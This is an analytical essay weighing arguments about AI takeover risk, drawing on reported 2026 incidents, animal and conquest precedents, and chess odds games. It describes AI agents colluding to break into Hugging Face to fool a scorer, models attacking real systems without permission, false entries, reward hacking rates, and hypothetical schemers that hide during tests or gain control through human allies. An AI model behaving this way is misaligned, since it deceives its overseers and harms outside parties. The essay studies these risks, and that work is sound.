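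He concedes that the analogy is "very much broken" in other respects, since people create AI and ants did not create people. This does not weaken his argument much, because he uses the ants to show what loyalty might fail to achieve, not to estimate how likely an AI is to be loyal.

### The evidence of 2026

Cotra's comparison and Barnett's lead to different expectations about the systems that developers have already trained. Several events in 2026 tested them.

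In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent had to break into a piece of software in one specified way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and found that many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks.

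The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked and how to fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

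The agents knew that the attack was outside their task and unethical. METR found that they joined in because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. At least one refused to take part after judging the attack malicious.

OpenAI did not want any of this, so the agents' aims conflicted with their makers' aims, as premise 2 describes. Training on human writing and selection by people had not prevented the conflict. But the agents' main aim was to pass a test, and METR did not find that they wanted to harm people or gain power over them. Some did want passwords and computers that the whole group could use, which fits Russell's point that a machine may seek things only because they help with almost any objective.

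The evidence on deception is also mixed. Agents had inserted false entries in about 7% of the records METR examined, though all the ones METR saw were small. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Cotra, another investigator, was less reassured. People read the same records, and she thought the agents could easily have tried to deceive those readers if that had been their focus.

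The investigation had limits. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators had six days on site, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Only a small share of the agents in the test joined the attack, but that share is not a rate of bad behaviour, because many of the others may never have seen the messages.

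In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In July, Anthropic had suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. In the assessment, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

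The models differed in how easily they stopped. Claude Mythos 5, the worst case, mostly continued in reruns where researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that it had permission. When researchers added signs that it did not, it was much less likely to continue. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but kept going in most reruns.

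These cases are more like the bottle factory that bankrupts its owner than like an alien invader. The models were doing what somebody had asked, with too little regard for anything else, which Wiener's example shows can still be dangerous.

People also seem able to reduce the problem. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic found no single cause, but it now thinks that leaving some safety training out of Mythos 5 was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse. This supports Barnett's view that developers shape how AI behaves. However, Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how serious the problem was. The company also has an interest in judging its products mildly, though it has given METR access for an independent inquiry.

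Evidence of cheating in ordinary tests covers more models. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a good score without doing what the task was for. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for many leading models across 25 scenarios. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself.

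Two other tests from 2026 produced different ranges. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes one, CheatBench, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The other, from the conference paper *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, covers 13 models, some of them older.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
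| CheatBench | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (a DeepSeek model) |

Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1% in Gray Swan's test and 11% in CheatBench, so a single rate describes a model only in the situations tested. One of the CheatBench researchers told IT Brew that an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes help.

The gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's range is harder to explain away, because all the models faced the same test. The worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, yet developers trained both on human writing, selected both for good performance and sold both to the public. The features that Barnett stresses are compatible with very different behaviour, and so is whatever makes AI seem alien. The details of training probably matter more. According to Gray Swan's report, quoted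 in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, models often learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing checks that don't require doing the work. A dog breeder could make a similar mistake by choosing puppies based only on how they behaved while she was watching.

Even a 0.8% chance of cheating adds up in a system that people use all day. An agent with 100 separate chances to cheat, each taken with a probability of 0.8%, has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Most such cheating would do little harm, but Gray Swan worries that a habit learned on small tasks will carry over to important ones.

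### From present systems to far more capable ones

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts the evidence about AI agents into means (the harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). The incidents of 2026 show that current training sometimes gives agents a motive to do what their developers have forbidden. A more capable system would have greater means but not necessarily the same motive, because developers will probably train it differently and may correct the faults they have found.

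The evidence against premise 2 also has a weakness, because good behaviour in a test becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a developer gives a new model a 10% chance of being a Schemer, like the job applicants in Cotra's story who behave well only during the trial. A model with good aims passes a given test 99% of the time. If a Schemer is bad at hiding and passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the model is a Schemer to about 2%. If a Schemer is good at hiding and also passes 99% of the time, the probability stays at 10%. A low cheating rate is therefore better evidence of good aims in a weak model than in a superintelligence.

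The two newer Claude models took harmful actions in the simulation only after correctly stating that it was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about using these results to predict what the models would do in the real world. It also warns that future models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it.

Gradual progress, which Barnett expects, would offer some protection here. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the first Schemers should be poor at hiding, and developers would catch some of them before any became good at it. But the developers would then have to change the aims of the models they caught. If they only trained a model until it stopped getting caught, they might end up with a Schemer that hides better.

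## What animals and conquests show about weaker and stronger agents

No conflict between people and a superintelligence has happened yet, so both sides in the dispute over premise 3 argue from older cases. Proponents point to the way humans dominate other animals, and to the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew empires. Sceptics point to cats and emus. Each side can pick the cases that suit it, so it helps to define a good precedent first. It would be a conflict in which one side was more intelligent and the other had more of everything else, such as numbers, weapons and territory.

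### The second species argument

Humans and gorillas split from a common ancestor about 10 million years ago and still share almost 98% of their genes, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024). Gorillas are much stronger than people, but they now survive only where people leave them enough forest. Russell's *gorilla problem* is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy once there are machines much more intelligent than they are.

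The general version is the *second species argument*, set out in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. When people and other animals want the same land, people usually get it, because of their superior cognitive abilities. If another "species" appeared with even better cognitive abilities, people would therefore lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value. The remaining premise is that AI will become such a species.

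These steps leave out what the newcomer wants, but Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) includes it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) Ngo argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with people's, and that the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

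Ngo was least sure that the AIs would have large-scale goals of their own. He was fairly confident that people would lose control if the AIs had such goals and the goals were bad. He pointed out that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence. A very intelligent machine without such a drive might never compete with anyone.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the argument in two lines: AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic", partly because people get to build this second species. He also regrets that it leaves out other ways species can meet, such as the friendship between a diver and an octopus in the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*. But he also describes Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska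 and refused to carry bear spray. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

Carlsmith starts from the premise that the newcomers are more powerful. The longer versions of the argument depend on a further step, from greater intelligence to greater power, and the evidence they offer for it is how humans came to dominate other animals.

### Whether cognition explains human dominance

If intelligence generally brought dominance, more intelligent animals would rule less intelligent ones. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats and have no obviously greater control over their surroundings than gnats do. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar abilities in the two groups, but neither ravens nor chimpanzees control the forests they live in. Humans are the only clear example of a species that dominates through its mind, and we cannot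 tell from one example which of humans' many unusual features was responsible.

Proponents can answer that intelligence matters only above some threshold. An elephant, for example, cannot plan a campaign against gnats and has no reason to want one. This reply is sensible, but it changes the claim from "the more intelligent species wins" to "a species that passes a certain threshold wins". Humans have already passed that threshold, so proponents then have to show that there is a higher one, or that being further above the first one also matters.

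Bostrom has also mentioned the Neanderthals, who come closest to being a separate species. They disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. But their brains were about as large as ours, and researchers still disagree about whether modern humans outthought, outnumbered or partly absorbed them.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared humans with their nearest living relatives in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant took three to five hours to complete them. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward as its hiding place moved or using a stick to reach something, and others concerned the social world, such as copying a solution, following a pointing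 finger or working out what somebody was trying to do.

| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | about 68% correct | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social world | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tests, and the chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of great apes, and if that simply gave people more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children stand out for their talent for learning from other people, which later gives them access to everything their society knows.

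Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list this study among several that they consider unfair to apes. The children had grown up in families where people often point at things, and the apes had not. The two groups also differed in age, in how researchers recruited them, and in where and how they took the tests. Leavens had earlier reanalysed another study and found that its two apes raised in human surroundings understood pointing about as well as the children.

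If Leavens and colleagues are right, part of the social gap comes from upbringing rather than evolution, which would make an individual's surroundings even more important. The age difference is also a problem for the tie on the physical tests, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Ten-year-old children would surely have beaten them, and the study cannot show how much of that lead would come from a more mature brain and how much from school.

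Grace makes the same point about surroundings by imagining Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of what Bob has came from the intelligence of Alice and of everyone who lived between them.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which attributes human dominance to "collective brains", groups whose members learn from one another over generations. In *Our collective brain* (2016), an essay in the Inquirer, he asks readers to imagine parachuting into a remote African forest with their colleagues, without tools or clothes, and competing with a troop of capuchin monkeys to have more survivors after a year. He expects the monkeys to win easily, since few office workers can make a fire without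 matches or tell which plants are poisonous.

Something similar has happened to real people. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions the explorer Robert Burke, whose expedition set out in 1860 to cross Australia. Despite their advanced equipment and long stay, its members did not learn how to live in the desert. Burke died there, though Aboriginal people had lived in the area for thousands of years.

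Individual cleverness can even be a disadvantage. Bitter manioc, a root vegetable, contains cyanide, and cooks make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, an article on cultural evolution, notes that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over time. A clever cook who judged each step by taste might therefore drop a necessary one, while a less inventive cook who copied her grandmother would be safe.

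A hypothetical example shows why population size matters so much. Suppose an average person has a one in a thousand chance of making a lasting improvement to a tool in their lifetime, and a genius has a one in ten chance. A genius living alone will probably die without improving anything. A million average people who share their discoveries will make about a thousand improvements in each generation, and their children will start with all of them.

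Henrich's real example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland about 10,000 years ago. Its people lost, or never developed, bone tools, fitted clothing, boomerangs and durable boats, while technology on the mainland continued to advance. Henrich attributes the difference to the Tasmanians having fewer people to learn from, not to any decline in their intelligence.

Individual reasoning still matters. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people design virtual objects on computers and found that reasoning played an important part in producing innovations. But groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. So the evidence suggests that individual intelligence doesn't fully explain human dominance, and it fits an explanation that combines reasoning, social learning and large numbers.

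Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that a step like the one from chimpanzees to humans can happen only once. Chimpanzees lack symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. Humans have both, and a machine could only extend them. Going from no physics to predicting the paths of the planets, for example, was a bigger change than any gain in the accuracy of those predictions could be. Vinding adds that physics, economics and game theory would apply to a superior mind too, so people could understand a good deal about it, whereas chimpanzees understand almost nothing about human politics.

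This is a good reason not to picture people as the chimpanzees. But people in the 10th century had language, tools and trade, yet they could not have recognised an air conditioner from its blueprint. A gap could therefore be dangerous even if it were much smaller than the one between having language and lacking it.

### Whether the culture explanation applies to AI

If human power comes from accumulated culture, then a machine as intelligent as one person is not impressive by itself. Grace says that human-level intelligence alone gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." But developers train an AI on a large part of what people have written, so unlike Alice, it starts with much of Bob's inheritance. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing this information and at coordinating with each other. If so, they would be in an even stronger position under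 the culture explanation than under the simpler story about individual intelligence.

Some of the inheritance is not on the internet. People pick up habits and skills by working alongside others, and a factory contains know-how that even its owner could not write down. A written recipe is probably enough to prepare manioc, but not to make computer chips. Grace thinks AI systems could learn such things too if people gave them the same opportunities that people have.

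Henrich says that innovation depends partly on how many minds a group has and how well they are connected. Copies of an AI could be very numerous and very well connected. A human apprentice needs years to learn what a master knows, while one copy could pass on a discovery to a million others in a day. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages during the cybersecurity test in July 2026 were already pooling what they had learned, although nobody had meant them to.

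However, chimpanzees had no libraries or factories when humans began to build theirs, whereas people will keep all of their own when AI becomes more capable, and will also have AI tools. Grace expects a moderately superhuman AI to add to this common stock of knowledge instead of building a rival one, for the same reason that a household today sells its labour instead of setting up its own economy. An AI's discoveries would then make people more powerful as well.

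The culture explanation therefore removes the best evidence that greater individual intelligence is enough to dominate, but it does not show that people are safe. It weakens Ngo's version of the argument less than the others, because Ngo says that intelligence gave humans control by letting them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AIs will eventually be better at the tasks this involves. On this view, the ability of a single machine matters less than how much AI systems learn from each other that people never learn.

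### Cats and emus

Cegłowski's Idle Words talk gives examples in which the less intelligent side can resist the more intelligent one. Stephen Hawking could not have got his cat into a carrier if the cat did not want to go, however much he knew about cats. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI on a server would also have no body and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. Albert Einstein could use his arms, but he would have had to rely on force, and the cat might have done well against him.

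Hawking could have asked an assistant to do it. A computer program could make the same request by email, so the example shows less than it seems to. But people might not obey the program. Hawking's assistants helped him because he employed them and people trusted him, which supports Grace's view that an agent needs money and standing as well as intelligence.

Cegłowski also doubts that a far superior mind could think like a human, since people cannot think like cats. But people share no language with cats, whereas an AI trained on human writing has a lot of evidence about how people think.

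The cat also wins less often than Cegłowski implies. An owner who gives up one day can try again the next with tuna or a towel, and nearly every cat that needs a vet ends up at one. The owner also decides where the cat lives, what it eats and whether it can have kittens. Over the cat's lifetime, the owner makes nearly all the important decisions, though intelligence isn't the only reason, since owners are also much larger than cats.

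The third case is the Emu War. In Cegłowski's telling, Australian troops with machine guns mounted on trucks went after the emus in the 1930s, and the birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won. Late in 1932, about 20,000 emus were damaging wheat around Campion in Western Australia, and the farmers asked for machine guns. The army actually sent only Major G. P. W. Meredith and two soldiers, with two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. One gun jammed during an ambush. When the men mounted a gun on a truck, the truck could not keep up with the birds, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire.

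The army withdrew the men after about a week, then sent them back until December. Meredith claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, which is exactly ten rounds per bird and so looks more like an estimate than a count. Even if his figure is right, the soldiers killed only about 5% of the emus.

The farmers did much better with bounties. In six months of 1934, hunters claimed 57,034 of them, nearly 58 times Meredith's total. Farmers also put up fences, and Western Australia still maintains a barrier more than 1,000 kilometres long to keep emus and other animals out of its farmland. Several hundred thousand emus live in Australia today, but the farmers kept the wheat fields. On Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island, where emus had nowhere else to go, European settlers had already wiped them out in the 19th century without machine guns.

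This longer history reverses Cegłowski's moral. The emus won the first round, but people then used methods that no emu could understand or prevent. People could safely lose the first round because emus do not counterattack, whereas people might shut down an AI that tried to take control and failed. The people fighting the emus also had money, guns and the government on their side, so the case doesn't show whether intelligence can make up for a lack of them. It does show that a scattered population is hard to wipe out, which suggests that the world's roughly eight billion people would be too.

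### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquests are a better precedent in one way, because the winners sometimes had far fewer people. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, compares three conquests from the early 16th century.

| Commander | European force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men at first, about 1,000 at the end | The Aztec empire of several million people | Took the capital, Tenochtitlán |
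| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers at first | The Inca empire, which was even bigger | Seized the emperor; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 men | Much richer and more populous states | Captured and held important ports |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if its members know little about the place and are fighting among themselves. He thinks technology was only part of the reason. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés. Kokotajlo says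 that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

The Aztecs, the Incas and the peoples around the Indian Ocean were as intelligent as the Spaniards and the Portuguese. These cases therefore illustrate differences in technology, knowledge and strategy, and cannot show that a more intelligent side would win.

The table also understates the size of the winning side. By the final assault on Tenochtitlán, between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors were fighting alongside the Spaniards, so at most about one attacker in eighty was Spanish. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule. Pizarro arrived in Peru just as a civil war was ending, and some Inca generals later helped him. Afonso also depended on local allies.

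Many historians give disease more weight than Kokotajlo does. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and spread through a population with no immunity. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir several years before Pizarro's invasion, and their deaths led to the civil war. Kokotajlo replied to critics that even if disease cut the empires' strength by 90%, a force that seemed to have beaten odds of 10,000 to 1 would still have beaten odds of 1,000 to 1. His critics answered that losing so many people ruins the chain of command and the harvest, so strength falls much more than population does.

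Smallpox cannot explain all of the conquerors' success. Cortés had already taken the Aztec emperor hostage before it arrived, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Afonso had no help from disease, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. His campaign therefore supports Kokotajlo's argument best of the three, although he wanted only ports, had better ships than his enemies and received reinforcements from Portugal.

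Kokotajlo denies that he chose only the successes, but other expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier tried to arrest Cortés and been defeated by him, marched about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four survived. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their land for about three centuries. The Spanish had much the same weapons in these expeditions as Cortés and Pizarro had. Neither the peoples of Florida nor the Mapuche had a single emperor for the invaders to kidnap, which may partly explain why they were harder to conquer.

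Kokotajlo can apply the conquistadors' successes to AI only if intelligence can substitute for their experience. He says that perhaps it would. No AI has experience of taking over the world, but a model's training data probably includes accounts of Cortés, Pizarro and many other conquerors. Reading about diplomacy is different from practising it, though, and nobody knows how far a very capable mind could make up the difference by thinking.

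The fate of the local allies may be more instructive than the numbers. The Tlaxcalans, whose city was already considering rebellion, joined Cortés to defeat the Aztecs. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of their allies too. Kokotajlo imagines a similar conflict in which some people use AI advisers to defeat others and the advisers end up in charge. The AI could start without an army of its own if it had allies who thought they were using it.

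### When the less capable side gets its way

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has looked for cases in which the weaker agent fares better. Rogelberg (2025), *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, reports a talk he gave that August. Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he wants developers to stop trying to dominate AI and instead make it care about people as a mother cares about her baby. Otherwise, he thinks, it will replace us. He says a mother and baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

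A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning because she wants it to be well and finds its crying hard to ignore. Evolution gave her these feelings, and other people reinforce them. Henrich notes that a norm requiring mothers to care for their children is much easier to maintain than one requiring fairness to foreigners, because the first builds on what people already feel. Developers would have to train a similar concern into an AI without knowing exactly how it works in mothers. Such concern is not universal even in nature. Carlsmith quotes the film director Werner Herzog on male bears, which sometimes kill cubs so that the mothers will be ready to mate again.

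The baby also controls less than Hinton suggests. It can demand attention, but its mother decides what it eats, where it lives and whether it gets vaccinated, regardless of what it wants. If AI cared for people in this way, they might be safe and comfortable but have lost control of their future. Most babies grow up and take over these decisions, which people in the care of a superintelligence might never do.

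Hinton's example does not count against premise 3, because a loving mother and her baby do not have conflicting aims in the relevant sense. He is proposing a way to make premise 2 false. He expects most such AI "mothers" to want to keep their maternal instincts, since they would not want people to die, but that would help only if the instincts were right to begin with.

People give their pets food, shelter and medical care because they are fond of them and keeping them is fairly cheap. But this care depends on the owner. A dog cannot object when its family moves to a flat that does not allow dogs and leaves it at a shelter, and breeders have given some dogs flat faces that appeal to people but make it hard for the dogs to breathe.

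Employers have more real control over experts who know far more than they do. A patient can refuse an operation, and a company's owners can dismiss a brilliant chief executive. This control works without affection because the expert wants to be paid and to keep a good reputation, the employer can ask for a second opinion, and courts and licensing bodies can punish fraud. The expert is also usually ahead in only one field and cannot overpower the police.

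This is the most useful of these examples for anyone who hopes to control AI without being sure of its aims, but its safeguards could weaken as AI improves. If three experts independently check a plan, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8%. If the three are copies of one AI with the same blind spot, the chance is still 20%. If they are working together against their employer, their approval is no evidence that the plan is safe.

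## What handicap chess shows about skill against resources

Steel weapons, smallpox and tens of thousands of allies all helped Cortés, so nobody can say how much of his victory came from skill. An odds game in chess is a cleaner test, because only the number of pieces the stronger player starts with changes. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full side without the king is worth 39.

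### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal played a series of odds games against Stockfish 14 at full strength and reported them in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023). Stockfish was rated about 3550, while titotal is a casual player rated about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. In an even game, the Elo formula would give titotal about one chance in 1.3 million.

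| Stockfish started without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won about nine games in ten |
| Two bishops | Won two games and lost two |
| Rook | Lost about 20 in a row, then drew one, and won one about 30 games later |
| Knight | Lost every game |

titotal avoided risks and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. With the queen gone, Stockfish starts with 30 points against 39, so the human has 30% more. Once each side has lost its bishops and knights, the count is 18 against 27, and the human has 50% more. There are also fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook was harder to use because a rook usually stays in its corner for the first part of the game. By the time it could join in, titotal had usually lost most of the lead.

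titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster and thought it pointless to discuss the details of the fight. titotal replied that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish, with an extra queen, and that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for any intelligence to overcome. In chess that is certainly true, since a lone king cannot give checkmate, whoever is moving it. But the experiment gave a misleading idea of where the limit is, because Stockfish is bad at playing from far behind.

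Stockfish picks the move that scores best against the strongest reply. Suppose it is losing and has two moves. The first leaves it four points down whatever happens. The second sets a trap that wins the game unless the opponent finds the one right answer, which would leave Stockfish six points down. Stockfish scores the trap as if the opponent will find the answer, so it plays the first move and loses slowly. If a player like titotal would miss the answer 30% of the time, the trap is the better choice. titotal wrote that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by picking traps that suit a particular human.

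### Playing for human mistakes

Leela Chess Zero, a free engine developed by volunteers, has since shown how much this matters. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who randomly picks each option a third of the time cannot lose in the long run, but cannot win either. Playing paper is much better against an opponent who nearly always plays rock, but anyone who keeps playing paper can lose to scissors.

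Leela's developers accepted the same risk. At first they used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, this worked poorly when several pieces were missing. Without its bishops, the network seemed to play as if it still had them, and it neglected its weak pawns. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers then trained the network further on knight-odds games between the older version of Leela and an engine that imitates strong human players.

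The retrained Leela does the opposite of what titotal did and avoids exchanges, even when that means retreating a piece to a worse square. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to tune the engine, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that this is because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. Leela also steers towards unusual pawn structures that few people have experience with.

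A change to the way the engine searches helped further. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested it at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

An engine of this type builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more of its search on the moves that turn out well. Joshi's version does this for its own moves throughout. For the opponent's replies, it stops adjusting after a set number of looks and then samples them in the proportions reached by then. It therefore still expects some replies that deeper search would expose as blunders, much as a human who doesn't look that far ahead might still play them. With ordinary search, searching longer eventually made Leela play worse, because it found the answers to its own traps and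 stopped setting them.

Leela would have been a much harder opponent for titotal than Stockfish was. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put Leela's strength without a queen at about 1800 on the Lichess scale for games of moderate length. On that scale titotal was rated 1600, which gives an expected score of 24% against Leela, compared with about 90% against Stockfish. The developers later put Leela at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. Even if Leela is rated 2000, titotal's expected score falls to 9%.

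Leela is no stronger than Stockfish in ordinary chess, so the first experiment mostly measured how unsuited Stockfish was to the task. Any odds result has this weakness, because it shows only whether a particular player could overcome a handicap, and a player who prepares differently may do better.

### Results by handicap and time limit

In chess, "3+2" means that each side has three minutes plus two seconds for every move. Bullet games give each side a minute or two, blitz games a few minutes, rapid games about fifteen minutes, and classical games an hour or more. Leela usually moves within a second or two in all of them, so almost all the extra thinking time in a longer game goes to the human.

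In 2024 Leela started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. According to Marcogio9, the best earlier result for an engine under such conditions was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin played Leela at the same odds with an hour on his clock. Naphth (2025) found the match symbolic because Benjamin had worked for IBM on Deep Blue's rematch with Kasparov. In a forum post in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Blass (2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin won two games, drew five and lost one. That week Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to Leela 8½ to ½ in blitz at knight odds.

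The largest test at classical time controls took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 19 strong players who played Leela for prize money at a chess club, with 90 minutes per side plus 30 seconds per move. In most games, the human started with an extra rook. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5, while playing up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

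In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of which gave each player three minutes and no added time, so the organisers allowed an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, then won by 20 to 14 despite losing on the first day. Nobody else reached an even score. Beating Leela usually took more than 70 moves, so the extra second per move gave players well over a minute in addition to their original three.

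A second challenge opened on 21 March, in which Leela played without its two knights and each player had three minutes for the whole game (3+0). The prize would go to the first player to have at least ten wins and be ahead overall. Kaufman expected that winning it would probably take a player rated about 2700, although Kacper Drozdowski, an International Master, had just beaten the bot convincingly in practice games with an extra second per move (3+1).

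| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Caruana | 3+2 | 8½ of 9 (94%) |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Knight | Lenderman | 15+10 | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60+30 | 3½ of 8 (44%) |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 44½ of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3+2 | 9½ of 14 (68%) |
| Rook | Jerusalem field, average rating 2166 | 90+30 | 22 of 31 (71%) |
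| Two knights | Jerusalem, mostly juniors | 90+30 | 2½ of 5 (50%) |
| Queen (opponent gives up a knight) | Xiong | Mostly 3+1 | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Queen | Players over 3000 at bullet on Lichess | 1+0 | 363 of 446 (81%) |

In the four knight rows, Leela's score falls as the time limit grows, even though Caruana and Nakamura are much stronger than Benjamin. Similarly, in the two large rook samples, Leela did about as well against masters and promising teenagers with 90 minutes as against the world's best players with three minutes.

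The published ratings can be used to forecast how a single player would do. At rook odds, Leela's results correspond to a rating of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in classical play. A player rated 2500 with an extra rook is therefore 409 points weaker than Leela in blitz and should score about 9 points from 100 games. In classical play the same player is 179 points stronger and should score about 74. The classical figure may be too high, because many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably better than their ratings. The project estimates that a classical match at rook odds would be even for someone rated 2400, which gives the 2500 player 64 points from 100.

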